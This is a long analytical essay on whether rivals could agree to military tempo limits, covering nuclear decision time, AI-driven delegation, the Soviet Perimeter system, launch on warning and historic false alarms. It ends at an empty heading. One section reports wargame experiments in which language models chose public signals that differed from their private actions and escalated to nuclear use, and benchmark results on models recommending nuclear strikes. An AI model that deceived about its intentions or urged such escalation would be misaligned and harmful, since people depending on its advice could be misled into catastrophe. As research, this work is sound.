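# Limits on military tempo as an alternative to constraining AI: can rivals agree to slow down?

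## Decision time, delegation and limits on tempo

A tempo limit is a rule that slows weapons, forces or procedures so that leaders have longer to decide in a crisis. Rivals can agree on one, or a single state can adopt it alone. The idea predates military AI and comes mostly from nuclear strategy, where planners have worried since the late 1950s about how few minutes a president would have to decide with missiles on the way. Armed forces want AI partly because it is fast. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the worry that a race to build more capable systems would speed up the automation of warfare, shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and make states more likely to hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. If states are drawn to delegation because leaders have too little time, governments that fear it could try to negotiate limits that give leaders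 more time.

### The clock

Decision time is the stretch between credible warning of an attack and the last moment at which a chosen response is still possible. For a missile attack it comes out of a subtraction:

$$\text{decision time} = \text{flight time} - \text{detection and assessment} - \text{transmission and execution}$$

During detection and assessment, satellites and radars pick up a launch, analysts judge whether it is real, and an emergency conference briefs the leader. Transmission and execution runs from the leader's order until the retaliatory missiles are clear of the incoming ones.

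Take a missile fired from Russia at the United States. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, put the flight at under thirty minutes and the president's share at twelve minutes at most, a figure they take from a 2012 commission of the disarmament group Global Zero. They allow two minutes for launching land-based missiles. That is probably too few for this purpose, because nuclear explosions can still catch a missile that has only just left its silo. A 1975 report from the RAND research organisation, which the National Security Archive (2019) has posted, gives about seven minutes from the president's decision to missiles at high altitude. With seven minutes for execution and twelve for the president, eleven remain for everything that comes before:

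$$30 - 11 - 7 = 12$$

Twelve minutes is at the high end of the estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimates of less than ten minutes. In a timeline from NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the president has two or three minutes at best, after the warning system has spent most of the half hour confirming that the attack is real. Much of the procedure is secret, so outsiders cannot settle which figure is right.

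A submarine close to the coast halves the first term. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, gives fifteen minutes for that flight. As Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes the procedure, up to 400 American missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of an order. In some high-threat situations the briefing may shrink to thirty seconds, and the president may then have six minutes or less to decide. Blair does not tie the six minutes to submarines in particular, but they show how tight the sum becomes:

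$$15 - 4 - 5 = 6$$

Detection, checking, the conference call and the briefing now have to fit into four minutes. If they took eleven minutes, as in the first example, the president would have no time left to decide. The flight can also take less than fifteen minutes, because a submarine missile can fly a flattened path that is lower and quicker than its normal arc. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that such flights could take about as long as a land-based missile needs to launch. Execution would then use up the whole flight time, leaving no time for a decision even with perfect sensors.

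This arithmetic assumes that the leader wants to fire missiles before the attack destroys them. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) stress this in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses. Silo missiles create the pressure because the United States can see the attack coming but cannot move them. Submarines on patrol survive, and bombers can relocate if the warning is good enough. A president can always choose to wait. Chambers and colleagues also expect leaders to go back and forth between working out what has happened and weighing what to do about it, rather than move straight from warning to options to order, as is usually assumed. The deadline therefore applies only to launching before the missiles are destroyed. A state that can absorb the first strike has days to decide how to respond.

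Chambers and colleagues distinguish "highly constrained" decision windows, which last minutes, from constrained ones, which last hours or a few days, and they think the longer windows are more likely to arise. Their example is a regional war in which an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon, and the pressure to decide quickly comes from a worsening battlefield, allies losing their nerve, and fear of the next strike. This pressure does not depend on missile flight times, which is one reason tempo limits cover armies and exercises as well as missiles.

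### What AI does to the clock

AI affects detection and assessment most directly. Early-warning systems are already partly automatic, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes what newer software could add. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of past ones, or spot faulty sensors, which would be useful because technical failures have caused several false alarms. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) studies American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, links, people and procedures behind any nuclear order. It draws the hopeful conclusion that clearer warning data would leave time for a longer conference with more people in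 it.

If detection and assessment took no time, the president would have eleven more minutes in the first example above and four more in the submarine case. Real gains would be smaller, because part of the work is hard to speed up. Agahi points out that detecting a launch is a different task from judging whether it is a threat, and the judgement depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

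The leader may also not get the saved minutes, because commanders can use them to move sooner. Hays says the Pentagon's project for linking sensors and weapons across all its services, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, aims to operate inside an adversary's decision cycle. That means acting before the other side has finished reacting to the last move, so time saved by one side would be lost to the other. The project is for conventional war, though Hays considers its tools directly relevant to nuclear forces. An analysis from the National Defense University, the Pentagon's staff college, holds that the pace of operations already exceeds what people can follow unaided.

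A rival's AI can create time pressure where there was none, which is worse than increasing pressure that already exists. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), consider missiles on trucks, which survive by moving and hiding. Swarms of reconnaissance drones might find them, with algorithms to combine the drones' data with radar and satellite images. A state that had relied on hiding might respond by putting more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning, that is, after sensors report an attack and before the incoming warheads arrive. Its time to decide would then fall from days to minutes, even though no one had built a faster missile.

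### Steps of delegation

Delegation means handing a decision, or the effective power to shape it, to a subordinate or a machine before the moment of choice. For example, Blair writes that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders extensive advance authority to release nuclear weapons, and that Washington withdrew it at the end of the Cold War.

Delegation to machines comes in degrees. At the lowest level, software sorts data and so determines which signals a person sees first, or sees at all. This is now ordinary practice. According to Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI had become integral to how the command interprets data. At the next level, software proposes options. Kimball imagines leaders under attack receiving a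 list of countermoves from an algorithm, and warns of automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement.

At the next level, the machine acts unless someone stops it. This is a bigger change than it may look, because at earlier levels nothing happened if the human did nothing. At the last level, the machine acts alone. American policy has rough equivalents for weapons in general. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, an operator-supervised one picks its own targets while a person watches and can halt it, and an autonomous one needs no further human action once someone has switched it on. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these categories depend mainly on the operator's role, and that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. According to an article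 in Just Security, even specialists routinely conflate the terms.

When decision time is short, the degrees of delegation become hard to tell apart. A veto matters only if a person has time to use it, so a system that acts unless someone stops it within two seconds in practice acts alone. Likewise, a president who chooses from three machine-generated options after a thirty-second briefing still formally makes the decision, but has handed a good part of it to the machine.

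### Two routes

Governments that dislike this prospect can constrain the AI, and most official effort has gone into doing so. The Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved a draft law with similar wording in June 2026. The best-known promise on nuclear weapons came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them.

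Such promises rule out the last step of delegation, but they restrict the earlier steps much less and set no minimum time for a decision. A president who approves a machine's recommendation ninety seconds after first hearing of it has still kept the promise. Kimball calls the principle of a "human in the loop" necessary but clearly insufficient. Rules about software also need updating as the software changes. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, discussed in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and a review every year after that, to keep pace with AI.

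The other route is to slow military forces without restricting their software. A limit on where missiles may be placed, or on how quickly crews can fire them, works the same way whether a warning centre uses neural networks or telephones. It addresses the motive for delegating decisions to machines. It may also be easier to check, since missiles and armoured divisions are physical objects and a rival's code is hidden from view. States already impose some delays on themselves. Hays notes that the electronic locks on most American nuclear weapons exist partly to add friction and leave room for a last human check.

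The main objection to this route is that speed has a military purpose. Chambers and colleagues judge that the ability to fire promptly helps deter attack, because an enemy planning a first strike cannot be sure of destroying American missiles before they launch. They advise keeping that ability and relieving the time pressure through better warning, better-prepared advisers, and forces and command links that survive an attack. Slowing down would therefore require a government to give up something it values. Extra time also does not stop governments from delegating decisions for other reasons, such as cost or distrust of their own officers. The two routes are compatible, and Kimball asks for both a commitment to human control and a move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation.

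### What a tempo limit can act on

| Target of the limit | Example | How it adds time |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | Keeping missiles farther away, or banning tests of flattened paths | Enlarges the first term of the subtraction |
| Launch readiness | Storing warheads apart from missiles | Preparations for an attack give warning before the flight begins |
| Notice of movements | Announcing an exercise weeks ahead | Observers need less time to tell a drill from an attack |
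| Rules for encounters | Set distances and signals for ships and aircraft that meet | Fewer incidents start a clock at all |
| Pauses for communication | A hotline, or a fixed wait before the next step | Leaders can ask before they answer |

The effect of reducing launch readiness depends on whose weapons slow down. Suppose the United States alone altered its silo missiles so that they needed an hour to fire. Firing them would then take longer than a Russian missile's flight, leaving the president no time to decide to launch before impact. That might be a good thing, since nobody could then fire those missiles on a false alarm, but the president would have longer to decide only in the sense that the plan would now be to ride out an attack before responding. Washington would get more warning only if Russian missiles took longer to launch. Brown and Lewis argue that de-alerting, which means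 lengthening the time a weapon needs before launch, could increase the pressure on a president in mid-crisis if strategy and doctrine stay the same.

### Three tests

Any of these limits would help in a real confrontation only if rivals could agree on it, verify compliance, and keep to it in a crisis.

A limit counts as agreed if both rivals were free to refuse it and accepted it, either in a treaty or through matching public steps. A state that slows down when its rival does not may be acting sensibly, but this does not show that rivals can agree.

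A limit on tempo is verifiable if the other side would notice a breach before the cheater could benefit from it. The key measure is therefore breakout time, which is how long a party needs to undo the limit and gain from doing so. Trucking warheads back to hundreds of silos would take a while and be hard to hide, but no satellite could see a technician removing a safety pin inside a closed silo.

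A tempo limit counts as kept if it stayed in force through at least one serious confrontation between the parties. Years of compliance in calm periods are weak evidence, because the temptation to break the limit is greatest in the crises it was written for. If no such confrontation has happened, it is too early to judge whether the limit has been kept.

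## Does lack of time lead states to delegate?

A tempo limit could pass all three tests and still not reduce delegation, depending on why states delegate. If leaders delegate because they have only minutes to decide, an extra hour should make them less inclined to do it. An extra hour matters much less if they delegate because they expect to die in the first strike, or because a machine's threat frightens a rival more than a president's.

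### Eisenhower's advance authority

In May 1957 President Eisenhower approved a policy that allowed senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances without asking him first. He had given air-defence forces similar authority the year before, and the commanders received detailed instructions in 1959. They could act if an attack left no time to obtain the president's decision, or if they could not reach him.

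Lack of time was therefore one of the official reasons. It was a real one for air defence, since a crew with a Soviet bomber in range had only minutes to shoot. It explains less about why Eisenhower delegated the authority to retaliate. The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile successfully in August 1957, three months after his decision, and its bombers needed hours to reach the United States. In most conceivable attacks on the American mainland, he would have had longer to decide than any of his successors. But the first bomb on Washington might have killed him or cut him off from his commanders.

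Lack of time also makes it hard to explain why the policy ended. According to Blair, Washington withdrew the advance authority when the Cold War ended. A Russian missile took as long to arrive in 1995 as in 1985, but an attack had become far less likely, and that seems to have mattered more.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union delegated partly to a machine. Its leaders approved the Perimeter system, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, in 1974, and it entered service in 1985. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe its sensors and its central logic. With the activation at the start and the rockets at the end, the sequence ran like this:

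1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on. In normal times it lay dormant.
2. A network of sensors measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the readings indicated an explosion, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked.
4. If the link worked, the leaders kept the decision.
5. If the link was dead, launch authority passed to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.
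6. That officer could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Perimeter never launched anything by itself, because a person still had to take the last step. The automatic part determined who had the authority to launch. That is a lot to leave to sensors and a phone line, especially since the officer in the bunker would have had little way to check the information from them.

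The underlying fear was decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders before they can order a reply. Short missile flight times contributed to this fear by leaving leaders less time to respond. American missile submarines could already threaten Moscow at short notice in 1974. The Pershing II, which Soviet planners thought could reach Moscow within minutes, arrived in West Germany only in late 1983, too late to explain the original decision. But even a leader with a full hour might spend it waiting to see whether the warning was real, and be killed before giving the order.

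Defenders of Perimeter argue that delegation gives leaders more time to decide. The best known of them was Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system. Without a backup, a Soviet leader who saw a radar warning had to either fire on what might be a false alarm or wait and perhaps lose the chance to fire at all. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, because retaliation would follow even if he was dead.

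A little algebra shows how strong the effect could be. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the probability that the attack is real, *M* the harm of launching on a false alarm, and *L* the loss he attaches to suffering a real attack without reply. Launching at once looks better than waiting when

$$pL > (1-p)M$$

Now add a backup that would retaliate with probability *q*. Waiting costs him less, and the condition becomes

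$$p(1-q)L > (1-p)M$$

Suppose he counts *M* and *L* as equally bad. Without a backup, he launches once he thinks an attack is more likely than not. With a backup that works nine times in ten, he launches only when *p* is above about 0.91. The numbers are invented, but any backup he trusts raises the threshold. Here delegation gives him the extra time, whereas the case for tempo limits rests on the assumption that a lack of time leads states to delegate.

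Moscow did not tell the Americans about Perimeter during the Cold War, which fits this reading. A secret system cannot deter anyone, so any benefit must have come from calming Soviet leaders or from helping them retaliate after an attack. But the evidence that it calmed them is thin. It comes largely from later accounts by people who built or ran the system, and there is no known case of a Soviet leader holding back because Perimeter was on. The Soviet Union also kept its ability to launch on warning. And Perimeter added a new danger, because an accidental nuclear explosion and a broken communications link during an alert would have met the same conditions as a real attack.

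Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin gave the clearest modern statement of the premise in 2019. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave so little time to respond that the United States may need an automated system to guarantee retaliation. Washington has not adopted their proposal, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that the defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions.

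### The race to react first

Outside the nuclear field, speed and delegation are more closely linked. In a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that fear of losing quickly gives states a motive to automate. In a talk on the subject, summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he traced the effects of autonomous weapons to faster operations and less human control. Faster operations supply the motive, because a state that expects to lose a war in its opening hours will want forces that react before its officers can, even if it would rather keep the officers in charge.

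Altmann and Sauer (2017) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that a drone that decides on board can fire sooner than a remotely piloted one, which has to send data to an operator and wait for a command. This gives each side a reason to let its drones fire without waiting for an operator. Some ship-mounted and ground-based defences can already identify and engage targets without a person, because incoming missiles or mortar shells may leave too little time for a person to decide.

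Altmann and Sauer cite Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that Washington would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events moved faster than people could react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the US to reconsider. Work was worried that a rival's machines would react sooner than American officers, not that officers would have only a fixed number of seconds to decide.

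Altmann and Sauer expect two kinds of instability to follow: an arms race and crisis instability. They think the arms race would be hard to stop because much of the technology is civilian and cheap, unlike the materials for a nuclear bomb. For crisis instability, they use a definition from a 1985 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research arm of Congress, under which a weapon is destabilising if it adds reasons to attack quickly, before anyone has gathered reliable information. Each kind of instability worsens the other, because fast weapons make a crisis more dangerous and that danger gives states a reason to build faster ones.

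The shortage of time in this argument differs from the president's twelve minutes. A missile's flight time sets a deadline, so a longer flight gives everyone more time to decide. Drones in combat, like high-speed stock traders, need to react faster than their rivals. If both sides' drones had an extra second, the faster one would still win. Limits on missile flight times don't address this problem, but rules that keep opposing forces farther apart might help, because fewer encounters would depend on who fires first.

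Altmann and Sauer also mention a reason not to delegate. Autonomous weapons could destroy friendly forces too quickly for anyone to stop them, so armed forces have a selfish interest in keeping a person in the decision chain.

### Delegating with time to spare

Some delegation happens for reasons other than lack of time. Altmann and Sauer list lower staffing costs and protection against an enemy who jams or hijacks the control link among the attractions of autonomous weapons, and both advantages apply however much warning a leader gets.

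*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a current example, the American Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and picks out possible targets. Using it, twenty people in an army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to give senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Part of this haste was a response to Iranian launchers that fired and hid, but much of it was a choice, since the software helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Having more time to think will not lead commanders to give up automation if they are using it to set the pace.

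Nuclear delegation could also serve an aggressive purpose. Perimeter was designed to retaliate, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, imagine Russia invading a NATO member and announcing that a computer will launch nuclear weapons if the alliance intervenes. Such a threat is hard to believe when a leader must carry it out, because doing so would invite a ruinous reply and the leader would probably back down. A computer would not back down unless it was programmed to. Similarly, a driver in the game of chicken wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it.

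*Out of the Loop*, by Schwartz and Horowitz, tested how people who might be the target of a nuclear threat respond when the launch decision is automated. It surveyed 800 British adults in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. All of them read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 and a vague warning from Vladimir Putin to stay out, followed by an explicit nuclear threat. In one version of the threat, Putin kept the decision to launch, and in the other, an automated system would launch at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The members of Parliament read both versions, in random order.

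In the first survey, respondents put the probability of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin controlled it. The share strongly opposed to defying the threat rose from 10.9% to 20%. That survey stated that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which may have strengthened the effect, so the later two left that sentence out. Schwartz and Horowitz find some support for the effect in all three samples but call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Members of the public, but not the politicians, also thought an automated system was more likely to cause an accident.

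The surveys did not vary how much time anyone had, but they show that delegating might benefit a state even when nobody is short of time. That benefit would be hard to obtain in practice. In the surveys' story, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the machine was on, whereas a real government would have to prove this to an enemy with good reason to suspect a bluff. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Such states would worry about the survival of their forces and also want their threats taken more seriously, so both motives could lead them to delegate.

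There is a good case that no state will let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that leaders trust their own judgement and would not give away the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian rulers are even less likely to do so. China reserves nuclear command for the chairman of its Central Military Commission, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. The case is persuasive about leaders handing over the decision outright. It is weaker about arrangements that take effect after a leader's death, because the leader gives up no control while alive. Soviet rulers guarded their power closely and still approved Perimeter, an arrangement of this kind.

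### What the experiments vary

An ideal experiment would randomly give officials either ten minutes or an hour to make a decision, and count how often each group delegated it to a machine. The available studies each cover part of this design.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London came closest to varying time pressure in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The thirty possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave using tactical nuclear weapons a score of 450, threatening a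 strategic strike 850, and all-out war 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

Nine games were open-ended, with a cap of forty turns, and twelve had a stated deadline. The difference was largest for GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, and its median peak on the scale rose from 175, well short of nuclear use, to 900. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every deadline game. It reached all-out war twice, though both times the accident rule had raised a lesser choice to the maximum. Claude Sonnet 4 won less often with a deadline, falling from six wins in six games to two in six, while its peak stayed around 850 either way. Half the deadline games ended within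 two turns of the limit, some of them with last-minute nuclear gambles.

So a deadline can coincide with a drastic change in behaviour, at least in one model. But this isn't evidence about decision time, for several reasons. Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios, and acknowledges that their effect cannot be fully separated from the rest of the story. GPT-5.2's deadline games included fear of a first strike and a regime's fight for survival, which would be alarming however much time there was to decide. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, quoted in Uncrowned Armory, objected that the scoring seemed to reward whoever held a small advantage when nuclear war broke out. If so, the last turn before a deadline was an unusually good time to escalate.

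The deadlines in Payne's games set when the game would end, not how quickly the models had to decide. The models went through the same stages on every turn with or without a deadline, but a deadline limited their chances to reverse a defeat. A leader with weeks to think may feel the same pressure, for instance when an enemy is about to complete a conquest. Payne also measured escalation with the models already in charge, so his games cannot show what would lead a person to delegate to them. They do give a reason for caution about delegating, because a model that a government tested in slow scenarios could give quite different advice when time was short.

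Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (December 2026) reports a larger test, which found a milder effect of pressure. The benchmark, which Scale AI built with the Washington think tank CSIS, put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 responses. On questions about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear option between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model. Sentences that pushed towards a nuclear strike changed that rate by at most about eight percentage points, and for five of the models the change was too small to rule out chance. The country a model was advising mattered more. The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of responses for North Korea and 10% for the United States.

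Scale AI does not specify whether any of the added sentences mentioned a deadline, so this is a test of pressure in general. It is also a questionnaire, in which the models cannot lose to an opponent as time runs out, and this may explain part of the contrast with Payne. When asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave five identical answers for only 43% of prompts on average. This inconsistency is worrying if hurried staff rely on such advice, because they may not have time to repeat a question and notice that the answer changes.

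Experiments on people come closer to measuring delegation, because they test how far someone lets a machine's advice replace a judgement they have already made. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the best informed. Kahn and colleagues later gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

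Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what the instructions described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In rounds where a careful look at the picture was enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in roughly 45% of trials. Training may explain why cadets switched to wrong answers less often, but they also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

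Everyone in this experiment was in a hurry, so it cannot show the effect of a slower pace. The shorter time limits were also paired with more heavily obscured pictures, and no comparison isolates the effect of the three seconds. Still, the results suggest that hurried people don't always follow the screen. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress, so lack of time worsened their judgement without making them defer to the machine.

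### What an extra hour would change

If negotiators could give every leader an extra hour between warning and impact, a ship's missile defence would work as before, because the last seconds of an incoming missile's flight would be no longer. A national headquarters would gain more, because its staff could consult a second sensor, telephone the other side, and compare a machine's list of options with their own. Officers would still have the software but would be in a position to overrule it. The premise is most plausible for headquarters, though it rests on reasoning like this rather than on any experiment. Even there, staff could use the hour to plan more strikes.

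Lack of time seems to have little effect on whether states delegate launch authority. The United States gave up advance authorisation although flight times had not changed. Russia kept Perimeter after the Pershing IIs had gone, and the commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on duty. The Russian case is a weak test, since American submarines remained and the shortest flight to Moscow may hardly have changed. An hour would help a leader who needed to leave the capital or give an order, but not one who wanted to wait for the explosions before believing in the attack. That leader needs a successor, a bunker and a working radio, which is close to the advice Chambers and colleagues give Washington. A government that automates its threats to frighten a rival, or its targeting to save staff, would have no reason to reconsider if it had more time.

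More time would therefore make states less inclined to rely on a machine's advice, but would do little to reduce their incentive to arrange retaliation in advance. It could still prevent a war by improving the decisions people keep for themselves. AI Frontiers points out that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous options came up in the first days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to talk themselves out of them.

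## Launch on warning: the attempt to give up the fastest option

A government could escape the twelve-minute deadline by dropping launch on warning from its plans, without moving a missile or signing a treaty. In principle, this is the easiest tempo limit to adopt. American officials have cautioned against launch on warning since about 1960, but every president since Jimmy Carter has kept the option.

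### Why states wanted it

In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a scientist advising the White House, told President Eisenhower that sensors that detected Soviet missile launches would leave time to fire American missiles before the Soviet ones landed. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, disliked the idea. According to a witness whose account the National Security Archive cites, he told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived.

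McNamara settled for 1,000 missiles in hardened silos. By 1970 American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon put several accurate warheads on each of its heaviest missiles, so that one missile could destroy several silos. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran of the Pentagon, thought the United States could respond by acquiring a first-strike capability, launching on warning, or moving the whole force to sea. He called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but conceded that the country might be forced into it.

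Bruce Blair put more weight on the vulnerability of the command system. Hundreds of missiles could survive in their silos and still be useless if the president was dead and the radio links were down. Planners doubted that their command system would still work after an attack, and in Blair's account they therefore prepared the force to launch before the links broke. He recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974.

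Launching early did not reliably solve that problem either. A 1981 Pentagon study found that in an attack by Soviet submarines, the first strikes would hit the American command system 3.5 minutes after the first missile left the water. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the main American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers called an emergency conference. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him aboard. The attack was a training scenario that had accidentally entered the live warning computers. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that none had detected a launch, and ruled it a false alarm after about six minutes.

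On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and silo missiles, showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The display then cleared, but soon afterwards it showed land-based missiles. Real submarine missiles could have landed within fifteen minutes, so bomber crews started their engines while duty officers telephoned the warning centre in Colorado. The sensors there had detected nothing, and the changing numbers did not fit a plausible attack. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had been writing 2s in place of 0s in the count of incoming missiles. The fault recurred three days later.

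Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Soviet satellite warning centre on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more, all with its highest confidence rating. Soviet ground radars could not confirm the launches until the missiles rose above their horizon, well into a flight of about half an hour. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even. After roughly five minutes he reported a malfunction, reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that the satellites were too new to trust. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket flames.

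On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket climb from the Norwegian coast on a path that resembled a submarine missile's. Brown and Lewis relate that it was a research rocket for studying the northern lights, and that aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used for nuclear orders. Norway had given notice of the flight, but the message had not reached the radar crews. A submarine missile fired from those waters could hit Moscow in little more than ten minutes, and the operators needed about eight to see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Historians disagree about how close Yeltsin came to a decision. He and President Clinton later planned a joint centre for sharing launch data, but it never opened.

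How much should a leader believe an alarm? Let *a* be the chance of a real attack in some period and *f* the number of false alarms expected in it. Let *c* be the chance that a second sensor wrongly confirms a false alarm. If both sensors always detect a real attack, then

$$P(\text{attack is real} \mid \text{both sensors report it}) = \frac{a}{a + fc}$$

In 1969 a White House analyst expected the new warning satellites to produce about one false alarm a year. If the chance of an attack in a calm year is 1 in 1,000, and a second sensor wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, then an alarm from the satellite alone would be real about 0.1% of the time, and an alarm from both sensors half the time. In a week so tense that the chance of attack is 1 in 100, an alarm from both would be real more than 99% of the time. The probabilities of attack and confirmation are invented, but they show why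 Nitze worried most about crises. A leader who would be undecided about these readings in a calm year would see them as near proof of an attack in a tense week, even if a fault had caused them.

The formula also assumes that the two sensors fail independently. Engineers at McDonnell Douglas, a missile manufacturer, relied on this assumption in the 1970s when they called the chance of two matching false alarms "infinitesimal". In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked properly, but the computers that passed their reports to commanders had faults that could have made several sensors appear to agree.

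### What the option buys and what it costs

Harold Brown, later Carter's defence secretary, made the case for keeping the option in 1970. A Soviet planner who thought the silos might be empty when his warheads arrived would find an attack on them "relatively risky and unattractive". The planner does not have to be sure of this. Suppose an attack would destroy 90% of 400 silo missiles, leaving 40. If the attacker thinks there is a probability *r* that the president will launch in time, the number of missiles he must expect in return is

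$$400r + 40(1 - r)$$

If *r* is one in four, that comes to 130, more than three times as many as if he were certain the president would wait. Most of that total comes from his doubt about what the president would do, so governments have preferred to keep the option without announcing that they would use it. A 1975 RAND report recommended developing the ability to launch under attack, but advised against declaring such a policy or making the missile force depend on it. Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in the United States appearing irrational to the Soviets on this point.

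Defenders also argue that a president who has the option need not use it. In the Congressional Research Service's summary of their view, a president can always wait for better information, and advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. The four alarms give this argument some support, since people doubted the machines every time.

Submarines weaken the case for launch on warning, at least for the United States. Several hundred American warheads at sea would survive an attack on the silos, so an attacker could expect devastating retaliation even if he was sure that the president would wait. William Odom, an officer on Carter's White House staff, also doubted that a prompt launch would achieve much. When planners added a launch-under-attack option to the war plan in October 1979, he pointed out that its targets were largely silos the Soviet Union would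 already have emptied. Debris and radiation from the first warheads to explode could also destroy American warheads arriving a few minutes later. A few weeks before the November alarm, Odom wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough".

A Pentagon study from the year before had objected on different grounds. A president could decide to retaliate within minutes, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The president and every possible successor would need to know the warning system thoroughly, and launch authority would have to pass quickly to a successor if communications failed. These are heavy demands for a modest gain in deterrence if a state has a large submarine force, though they are easier to justify if its submarines are few or easy to track.

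### A promise about intentions

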